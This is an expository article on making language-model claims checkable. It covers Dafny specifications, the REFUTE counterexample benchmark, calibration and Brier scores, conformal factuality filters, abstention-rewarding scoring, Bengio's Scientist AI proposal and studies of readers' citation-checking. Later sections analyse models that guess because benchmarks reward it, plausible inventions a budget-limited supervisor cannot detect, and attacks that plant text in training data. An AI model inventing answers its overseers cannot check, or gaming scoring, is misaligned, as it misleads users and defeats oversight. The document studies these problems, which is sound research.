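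Tools such as Dafny check a program against a formal description of what it should do, called a specification. A program can pass this check and still not do what its user wants. Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets it. A better specification would also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, but it would still allow a function that is too slow to use.

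Formal proofs are still useful despite this difficulty, because the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician who would need weeks to check an argument may need only an hour to check the statement and its definitions. But this check takes expertise, and a reader who sees only the word "verified" can't do it. Using a language model to compare the statement with the intended claim means relying again on a checker that isn't guaranteed to be sound.

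A high score on a proof benchmark doesn't show that a model translates statements well, either. Merlin-Bench supplies the formal task, so it measures whether models can find proofs. AlphaProof's Olympiad result has the same limit, because experts translated the problems. Relatedly, Mint notes that mathematicians still have to assess the October manuscripts' assumptions and significance.

Testing a specification on obviously wrong outputs can reveal gaps in it. For example, a sorting specification is incomplete if it accepts an empty list as the sorted version of "2, 1".

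### Refuting a program with one input

A single counterexample can refute a general claim. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with 0 and replace it whenever it finds a larger number. The program is right about any list that contains a positive number, but given "−3, −1" it returns 0 instead of −1. That input is a certificate that the program is wrong, and anyone can check it by running the program.

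Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested whether models can find such inputs. Their benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 wrong programs that people submitted to contests on Codeforces. The model receives the problem and the wrong program, and writes code that produces an input. Software checks that the input follows the problem's rules, then runs the wrong program and a correct one on it. The model succeeds if their outputs differ.

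In February 2025 the best result came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which broke 8.6% of the programs, or 8.9% after seeing worked examples. Sinha and colleagues estimated from the model's contest rating that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. Its score rose only to 9.3% when it also received a correct program, so not knowing the solution doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that refuting a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

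However, the programs were unusually hard to break, because the researchers removed those that failed on random inputs and favoured those that had passed many tests. The 8.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary bugs. The models are also from early 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

The search method also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 broke 15.1% of the programs when it wrote code to try many random inputs and compare the results with a correct program, but only 2.4% when it simply proposed an input. Without a correct program, models had to write a slow but simple one for comparison. About 35% of those attempts ended in a false counterexample, usually because the comparison program was wrong. Refutation therefore needs something trustworthy to compare against, which may not exist for a new problem. As with thread safety, a failed search doesn't show that a program is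 correct.

### Which everyday claims have certificates

A claim can have a certificate if its truth follows from information the checker already has. For example, two factors greater than 1 show that their product isn't prime. A seating plan that keeps certain guests apart needs no separate certificate, because anyone who knows which guests must be kept apart can check the plan directly.

A model can provide a certificate that a route is the shortest on a given map. Suppose the road from A to B is 5 km long, while the roads from A to C and from C to B are 2 km each. The model outputs the 4 km route through C and a number for each town: 0 for A, 2 for C and 4 for B. The checker confirms that the numbers at the two ends of every road differ by no more than the road's length in kilometres. Since the numbers for A and B differ by 4, every route between them must be at least 4 km long. The same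 check works for a map with thousands of roads, without the checker having to search for a route. But if the map omits a new bridge that allows a shorter route, the certificate is still valid for the map even though the model's route is no longer the shortest.

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" has no certificate of this kind. Exactly the same documents could exist if she was born in Warsaw or if she was born in Kraków and someone forged the records. A checker given only documents must return the same verdict in both cases, so it either accepts a false claim in the second or rejects a true one in the first. No such checker can therefore be both sound and complete for birthplaces. Claims about the common divisors of 212 and 159 don't have this problem, because their truth depends only on those two numbers.

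A model could get Lean to accept Curie's birthplace by adding it as an axiom, but the proof would then only repeat the assumption. A digital signature from an archive would be more useful, since it could show where the record came from. The reader would still have to trust the archive, which is reasonable in Curie's case but doesn't rule out every possible deception.

A certificate can still cover what follows from the records. If Curie was born on 7 November 1867 and received her first Nobel Prize on 10 December 1903, a program can confirm that she was 36 at the time. A system could cite sources for the two dates and certify the calculation, so the reader only has to judge the sources. This doesn't help with the claims about Curie's reputation and the lives saved, which are too vague to calculate. According to Sinha and colleagues, most claims, like these, can't be completely formalised.

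## Claims with probabilities attached

Most claims have no certificate, and the evidence for many of them leaves doubt. A model can express that doubt as a probability, as in "This train has a 70% chance of arriving on time." A single arrival can't refute or confirm this claim, because the claim allows for both a late train and a punctual one.

A long series of outcomes can still be evidence against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to each of 100 independent claims, and 70 of them turn out true. If the probabilities were right, we would expect about 90 true claims, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. The chance of 70 or fewer would be about 1 in 40 million. A result of 85 would be much weaker evidence, because a forecaster whose probabilities were correct would get 85 or fewer about 7% of the time.

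A chance of 1 in 40 million isn't zero, so the series doesn't strictly refute the probabilities the way one white raven refutes "all ravens are black". Somebody has to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. The calculation also holds only if the claims are independent. If the model took 30 of them from the same faulty almanac, one mistake could make all 30 false, and the 30 errors would be little more evidence against the probabilities than one.

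Hedging words are harder to test because they carry no fixed probability. One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%, so if 60% of a model's "probably" claims turn out to be true, nobody can say whether the model was overconfident. A developer could publish a scale on which "probably" means 70% to 80%, and outsiders could then test the model's claims against it. But this wouldn't help with "Her discoveries probably saved more lives than they ended", because nobody can establish whether that is true.

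### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage the forecaster uses. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. If half the days were wet, a forecaster could meet this requirement by forecasting a 100% chance of rain on every dry day and 0% on every wet day.

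The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the outcomes:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The table compares four forecasters on the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true.

| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | No | 0.25 |
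| 70% for every claim | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 claims (54 true), 40% for the other 40 (16 true) | Yes | 0.15 |
| 100% for every true claim, 0% for every false one | Yes | 0 |

The forecaster who gives 70% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, because the numbers don't help a reader decide which claims to check. The one who uses 90% and 40% is equally well calibrated and shows where most of the errors are. The Brier score separates these two properties. If s is the overall share of true claims, then

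Brier score = s(1 − s) + miscalibration − separation

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that are true. Separation is the average squared gap between that share and s. The forecaster in the third row has a miscalibration of 0 and a separation of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which gives 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

Honest forecasts also get the best expected score. If a forecaster believes a claim is true with probability b but states p, the score they should expect is b(1 − b) + (p − b)², which is lowest when p = b. Stating 90% when they believe 70% adds 0.04 to the expected score. However, a forecaster who chooses the claims can score near zero with statements such as "Warsaw is a city", so comparisons between models are fair only on the same claims.

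Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on particular subjects. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to every claim and is right about 95% of geography claims and 65% of claims about drug doses. With equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated on the whole set, but it is overconfident for anyone who asks only about drug doses.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities for the letters A to D matched how often those letters were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. An answer's probability is easy to measure in multiple choice because each answer is a single letter. In ordinary prose, a model can word the same claim in many ways, so the claim's probability is spread over many texts. If the model writes "I'm 90% sure", the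 number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and its calibration needs a separate test.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

With a number beside every claim, readers still have to decide which claims to trust. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, have the developer choose a single number instead, the share of answers that should be free of errors. Software then deletes doubtful claims to meet that target. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from past cases. It works as follows:

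1. Collect n questions like those that users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and give each claim a confidence score.
3. Have people label the claims as correct or incorrect.
4. For each answer, find the safe threshold, which is the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims.
5. Sort the n safe thresholds from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
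6. For each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into prose.

Suppose one of the calibration answers has four claims that score 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the claim at 0.6 is false. The cut-off has to be just above 0.6 to remove the false claim, so it also removes the true claim at 0.4.

With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th smallest safe threshold. If that threshold is 0.8, the software deletes every claim scoring below 0.8 from each new answer.

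A new answer also has a safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99 and there are no ties, the answer's safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the developer's threshold, so the shortened answer contains no errors. The chance of an error-free answer is therefore 90%.

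The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the software would have to delete far more true claims to meet it. The best practical scoring method in the experiments had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many supported each claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled each claim themselves. An answer counted as correct only if every claim in it was correct.

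| Task | Correct answers before | Correct answers after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | About 25% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | About 78% | About 93% | About a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The gain on biographies is large, but so is the loss of content. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy gave his date and place of birth and described him as a three-time nominee for a literary award. The shortened version leaves out all of this and keeps his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. In a mathematics problem that required adding three powers of the imaginary number i, the software removed the one power that GPT-4 got wrong, leaving the user with a correct but unfinished solution.

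The theory also allows the software to make claims vaguer instead of deleting them. If it is uncertain which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, the software can replace the farm with "Kentucky". Both deleting a claim and making it vaguer leave an answer that rules out fewer possibilities. If the software deletes every claim, the method counts the empty answer as correct.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% applies to whole answers, averaged over questions. It isn't the probability that a particular claim is true, and it may not hold for any one subject. Suppose 80% of questions concern famous people and 20% obscure ones, and the shortened answers are correct 97.5% of the time for the famous and 60% for the obscure. The average is 90%, but a user who asks only about obscure people gets correct answers only 60% of the time.

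The figure also averages over the possible calibration sets. A developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, which may be too low or too high. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the true rate varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A larger set reduces this variation. Stricter targets also require larger sets, because 99 answers can support a guarantee of at most 99%, and a guarantee of 99.9% requires at least 999.

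Empty answers can make the guarantee less useful than it sounds. If 30 of 100 answers are empty and 10 contain errors, 90 count as correct, but 14% of the 70 non-empty answers contain errors. This wasn't the main effect in the biography experiment, where most answers lost about half of their claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled each claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the subjective ones as correct. A labeller who considered "the most important woman in the history of science" subjective would have counted it as correct, so the guarantee of correctness does not ensure that a reader could check such a claim.

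The method depends on the assumption that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions, old and new, carries no information. If users in the example above start asking about famous and obscure people equally often, the share of correct answers falls from 90% to about 79%, even though the model and threshold are the same. Updating the model can also break the assumption, because the confidence scores may no longer mean the same thing.

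The experiments checked the guarantee's arithmetic but did not test this assumption. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of 50 questions at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the share of correct answers stayed very close to the target. But a random split makes the two halves alike. A harder test would be to calibrate on one month's questions and measure errors on the next month's, or to calibrate on history questions and test on medical ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the guarantee may fail if the questions change drastically, and point to versions of conformal prediction designed for such changes.

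### Making "I don't know" the better answer

A conformal filter removes doubtful claims after the model has written them. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change tests that reward guessing over *abstention* (declining to answer), because these tests encourage models to write such claims. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. WildBench gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

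They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but with a penalty of 2 guessing would pay whenever p exceeded two-thirds.)

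| Probability of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, now loses almost 3 points on average. Several exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used this kind of penalty.

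Researchers had already used penalties in special tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want them in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few extra tests can't outweigh many that reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. When the instructions omit the penalty, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may each do better under a different penalty, so choosing between them is partly arbitrary. If every question states its threshold, a single model can do best at all of them by abstaining more often as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. An outsider can test it by running the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates, without asking the model for a probability. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave this way.

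Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still guess when its search finds nothing useful. Readers also learn little about a particular answer from the threshold. At t = 0.75, a model gives its answer in the same form whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%.

The proposal works best for questions with one short answer. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a long biography as an error if it contains a single false claim, though they note that counting degrees of error would be more natural. If the test accepts only an exact date, "sometime in autumn" earns no credit even when it is true, so a model that isn't sure of the day has no reason to give the season.

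### Rewriting the training text

Conformal filters and threshold penalties both start from models trained on text in which true and false sentences look alike. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose changing that text. Their planned system, Scientist AI, would take a statement and return the probability that it is true, given the training data. The paper makes a mathematical case for this approach but does not present a finished system.

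The system's designers would first rewrite the training text so that every sentence in it is true. When they couldn't be sure of a sentence X, they would record that somebody asserted it, along with the source, place of publication and date. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, describes this as separating "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true".

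| Original text | Rewritten record |
|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", in a biography | This biography, published in this year, stated that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw |
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", on a web page | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" |
| The output of a program that subtracts 159 from 212 | 212 − 159 = 53 |

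Bengio and colleagues call the plain form "X" factual syntax. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data in this form. Hypotheses, whose truth the system has to estimate, use the same syntax. A user can therefore ask about "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" directly, and the answer should be the probability that she was born there, which may differ from the probability that a biographer would say so.

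The target for this probability is the Bayesian posterior:

P(y | x, D) = the probability of statement y, given the context x and the training data D

The system needs records of who said what, and when, to tell independent sources from copied ones. For example, suppose Curie was born in either Warsaw or Kraków, equally likely at first, and four sources each name the right city 90% of the time. If the sources are independent, and three say Warsaw and one says Kraków, the odds in favour of Warsaw are 0.9³ × 0.1 to 0.1³ × 0.9, or 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. But if two of the Warsaw sources copied the third, they add no evidence, and the probability falls to 50%.

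Calculating the exact posterior would take far too much computation, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Measurements and proofs cover few of the subjects that people write about, so the network's training data would contain little factual syntax outside science and mathematics. To compensate, Bengio and colleagues require a second component, the Explainer, to propose explanations for the records. For every record that somebody asserted X, one proposed explanation must be that X is true. Others might be that the author was mistaken or had a reason to lie. The network assigns each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for the data as a whole. The user could see the explanations that went into an answer alongside the answer itself.

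### What the proposal leaves open

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the rewriting step but no algorithm. The main requirement is to be cautious and treat text as somebody's assertion unless it records a measurement, a computation or a proof. Somebody still has to decide what qualifies, and recording a false statement as fact is a serious mistake because the mathematics treats everything in factual syntax as certain. If a faulty instrument reading enters the data as a fact, the posterior gives it a probability of 1, and no later evidence in the same data can lower it. A false sentence recorded as somebody's assertion does much less harm, because the system can infer that its author was wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect some errors in rewriting and suggest checks on data quality and more abstention where the stakes are high.

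The guarantee is also limited to honesty relative to the data. Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if its probabilities depend only on the data and the initial assumptions, and never on the effect an answer will have. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are thin or the initial assumptions are bad. If every surviving record of Curie's birth were forged, an honest system would report the city named in the forgeries with high confidence.

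Even honesty in this sense depends on the network coming close to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes, such as stating a probability above 95% where the posterior is below 90%, become rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the network's probabilities converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask, and the conclusion follows from that in a few lines. The proof doesn't address whether a real network would converge, which is the harder question.

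The proposal offers an unusual answer to the puzzle about "70% likely". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) pointed out that "harm will occur" can be turned into "the probability of harm, given the data, is between 0.9 and 0.95". Once the data and initial assumptions are fixed, the second statement is mathematically either true or false. A calculation could therefore refute it in principle, though nobody can carry out the exact calculation for a realistic system. In practice, outsiders would have to compare many predictions with what happened, as they would for any other forecaster.

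### Objections and replies

Some claims may have no truth value. Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" states a fact, and assigning it a probability seems to assume that it does. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data need only record that a certain person said it, which is true or false either way. They don't promise that the system would find moral truths, and they limit their claims about accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false. Recording who said what works fairly well for the sentence about Curie's reputation, since records of who ranked her first are evidence about how people regard her, but it doesn't settle how many people "widely" requires.

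A more practical worry is that the network might treat "X" as another way of writing "people say X", since most of its data are records of what people say. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact can explain many assertions. If a compound has a certain property, that explains why chemists in different countries and decades all report it, whereas a model that represented only assertions would have to account for each report separately. Training should therefore favour explanations that refer to facts. This is plausible for chemistry but less convincing for a popular myth, where people copying one another would explain the assertions just as well as the myth being true. Bengio and colleagues say their assumptions here need empirical tests.

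When asked after his talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of a hypothesis could drift during training, so that the network uses the words "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" to mean something slightly different. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out.

Another audience member objected that an adversary who knew about the rewriting could plant text to exploit it. Bengio replied that text from a doubtful website would enter the data only as a statement found on that website, and that the network would have to judge separately whether it was true. That protects against a single planted page, but a thousand planted pages that appear independent are more dangerous, for the same reason that copied sources were a problem in the Warsaw example. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the defence is partial and doesn't rule out attacks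 on the training data as a whole or on the rewriting software.

The network might also contain information that never appears in its answers. Researchers call the task of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio concedes that his approach doesn't fully solve this problem, but argues that being able to trust the system's confident statements is enough for safety, since people can treat "unknown" as a reason for caution. This standard is reasonable for a system that decides whether to block a risky action. It is less satisfying for someone who wants an answer, because a system could meet it by saying "unknown" to everything.

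Finally, a capable system might learn to shape events so that its predictions come true. The design forbids any training signal based on the effects of the system's answers, and Bengio and colleagues derive a bound from this and other assumptions:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

A predictor is dangerous here if its answers would raise the risk of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even after a safety filter withholds those flagged as too risky. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the share after training would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

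To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the filter made 10,000 particular misjudgements. If each had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because the example does assume it. One underlying fault could cause thousands of misjudgements together, as with the faulty almanac.

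### How experiments could count against Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues describe results that would count against their argument. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. The claim could still be false if they found none, because a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible predictors.

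The claims about honesty are easier to test. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the system's probabilities stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether they change appropriately when researchers switch it between the syntax for what someone said and the syntax for what is true. Popular myths would be good test cases. For example, the system should give "A website states that people use only 10% of their brains" a probability near 1, and "People use only 10% of their brains" a probability near 0. If both probabilities were high, the system would have learned what people say without learning to judge whether it is true.

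The full design calls for training a network from scratch, but a cheaper experiment could start with an existing language model. Researchers would fine-tune it on rewritten text and compare its accuracy and safety with those of ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues say this comparison could provide evidence for their approach. A model that still failed on the myths after this training would be evidence against it.

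## Who does the checking, and at what cost

The argument for checkability also depends on somebody checking the claims, and on this taking less work than finding the answers from scratch. Researchers have studied what readers do with citations, how well software checks claims for them, and how to use limited checking time.

### How often readers open the sources

People report far more checking than researchers observe. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a model's answers, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary with links to sources. They clicked a cited source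 on about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Readers can also check a summary by opening an ordinary search result, but they opened one on only 8% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% of visits without one. The answers to many of these searches probably mattered too little to be worth checking.

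People also check few references when they have a reason to check. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. The sample is tiny, and the systems date from July 2025. Experts may not do much better. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

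The effort of checking explains part of this. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions, with an average length of 283 words. Those with citations had 8.5 sources on average. At two minutes per source, a reader would need 17 minutes to check a text that takes little more than a minute to read.

### Citations and trust

Citations may affect how much readers trust an answer even if readers seldom open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people recruited online in March 2024. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences and shown with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while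 others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that adjusted for demographics, valid citations added 0.39 points compared with no citations. Trust with random citations was 0.27 points lower than with valid ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with none.

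Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random. The evidence for that is weak, because the estimated increase of 0.13 is only slightly larger than its likely standard error of about 0.1. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is. The evidence that valid citations raised trust is stronger, but the effect is small, about a sixth of the standard deviation of the ratings.

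Participants moved the mouse over a citation and saw its web address on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). The study counted this as checking, so it doesn't show what happens when people read the cited page. Checked answers got lower trust ratings, perhaps because people check when they already have doubts. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address didn't measurably lower their trust in later answers.

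Larger but less controlled evidence comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. Visitors to a website put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. They fitted a model in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the strength of the two systems and on differences between the answers:

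log-odds(A beats B) = strength(A) − strength(B) + β · (A's feature − B's feature)

A language model labelled whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. An answer's chance of winning rose with the number of supporting citations (β = 0.29) and almost as much with the number of irrelevant ones (β = 0.27). If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an advantage of one unit on the normalised scale in either count raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

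These are correlations. Voters may have liked answers with more claims for their thoroughness, and such answers have room for more citations of every kind. Still, if voters had opened the cited pages, we would expect irrelevant citations to count against an answer. Training a model on these votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones.

### Whether readers catch errors

Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had to judge every answer, so the experiment measures how well people check when they do check. A model had extracted details from three science articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of these details with plausible errors, so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reports that feeding predators reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%, while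 the false version mentions a 35% rise in breeding success.

Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's words, or a model's explanation of why the answer was right. People with the three paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged about as accurately. People with the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the false answers. For complicated answers, the full article may still be the best aid.

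The prompt told the model to justify the answer, although the model explained why some false answers were wrong. The experiment therefore mostly tests explanations that argue for the given answer, and a neutral assessment might mislead people less. Readers can also trust better aids too much. In the study of symbolic references, links to the data saved time and raised confidence but didn't help people find more errors.

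Confidence labels could tell readers which answers to check, but people interpret them differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

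### Automatic checkers

Software doesn't get tired or skip the sources, but its accuracy varies greatly with the task. The automated judge that assessed medical citations for SourceCheckup matched physicians' assessments 88% of the time. The entailment models that Chen and Li trained labelled only 68.1% of claims correctly, on a set where the evidence could be in text, tables or both. A program that always output "supported" would have scored 49.5%. The trained models never used the label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so they got all 501 of those wrong.

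Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose an answer contains 36 true claims and 4 false ones, and the checker correctly judges 90% of each. On average it flags 3.6 false claims and 3.6 true ones, so half of its warnings are mistaken.

A second checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, only 4% of false claims get past both. But checkers that learned the same myth from the same web pages will both accept it. This problem is extreme when a model checks its own answer without a source. Giving the checker the source text helps with false beliefs from training, but two similar models may still misread the same sentence in the same way.

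*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) suggests another blind spot that models may share. Madiraju took school arithmetic problems and added an unsupported statement to each question. In one version the statement was useless for the calculation, as in "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?" In the other it supplied a number, as in "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". The problem itself gave no price.

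A model given the useless statement replied that the problem contained no financial information, but when given the invented price, it calculated $42. Across four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters, the share of responses that called the question unanswerable was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the statement was usable. For the largest model, that share fell from 90.7% to 78.7% on questions about a person named in the problem. Models therefore flag missing information more readily than unsupported information they can use.

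But nothing showed that the invented price was false, and nobody told the models to reject statements in the question, so $42 is a reasonable answer to "if the price is $3, what is the total?" A separate test of the smallest Gemma model avoids this objection because it changed an intermediate number in a worked solution to one that the problem contradicts. The model reached the right final answer much less often with a wrong number than with a missing one (34.5% compared with 97.9% for late steps), and it pointed out the error only 34% of the time.

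The pattern changed when the models acted as judges. Madiraju gave them solutions with a deleted step or an invented fact and asked whether the answer followed. They accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step, which is often defensible because a reader can infer the step. The largest judge did better on invented facts but flagged only 29.3% of those solutions. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current judges.

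### A supervisor who sees only text

Mason and Anand (2026) argue in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that some of these failures have a deeper cause. They claim that a supervisor who sees only the model's text and can do only limited checking can't reliably tell a grounded answer from a plausible invention, however capable the model is.

Their first theorem concerns a model whose answer depends only on the question q. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In world B it doesn't, and an honest model should abstain. If honesty means doing the right thing with probability at least 1 − ε, the model needs

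P(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε

P(abstain | q) ≥ 1 − ε

The model can't do both at once, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. For the model to be honest in both worlds, they would have to add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1, and so impossible, whenever ε is below one half.

The second theorem allows the model to read documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. The supervisor checks an answer only if the check costs no more than a budget B. If checking a certain invented answer costs more than B in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same question and answer in both and gives the same reward. Training then changes the model's weights in the same way in both worlds. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the model to give that answer in world A and abstain in world B.

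Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on, because no later judge can recover information the first one lacked.

### What follows if an assumption is dropped

The theorems prove much less than the claim that text can't be checked. The first requires the same model to be honest in two different worlds. A real model has to be honest only in the actual world, and its weights depend on text from that world. If Yamamoto's study exists and other papers discuss it, the model may have learned about it. The contradiction doesn't follow unless the model is assumed to be the same in both worlds.

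The second theorem doesn't establish that equal changes to the weights lead to equal behaviour. Mason and Anand verified in Lean that the changes are equal, but they argue informally that the behaviour is too. A model with retrieval may find the study in world A and nothing in world B, so with the same weights it can answer in one world and abstain in the other. It could have learned to do this from questions that the supervisor was able to check.

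The budget also applies to each answer separately. If the supervisor can instead spend a total budget on a few expensive audits, inventing answers becomes risky. Suppose an unaudited answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an audit that exposes an invention costs the model k points. If the supervisor audits a share c of answers, inventing one earns on average

(1 − c) − c · k

If 10% of answers are audited, this is negative when k is above 9, so abstaining is better. Audits don't help with claims that nobody could settle.

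A citation can also bring the effort of a check below B, for example by pointing to the sentence that settles the claim, and the theorem then no longer covers that claim. Mason and Anand also exclude systems that reveal token probabilities, and arrangements in which a second judge examines the original answer more closely. Within these limits the theorem is still important, because a supervisor who never does a demanding check gets no direct evidence about the claims that need one.

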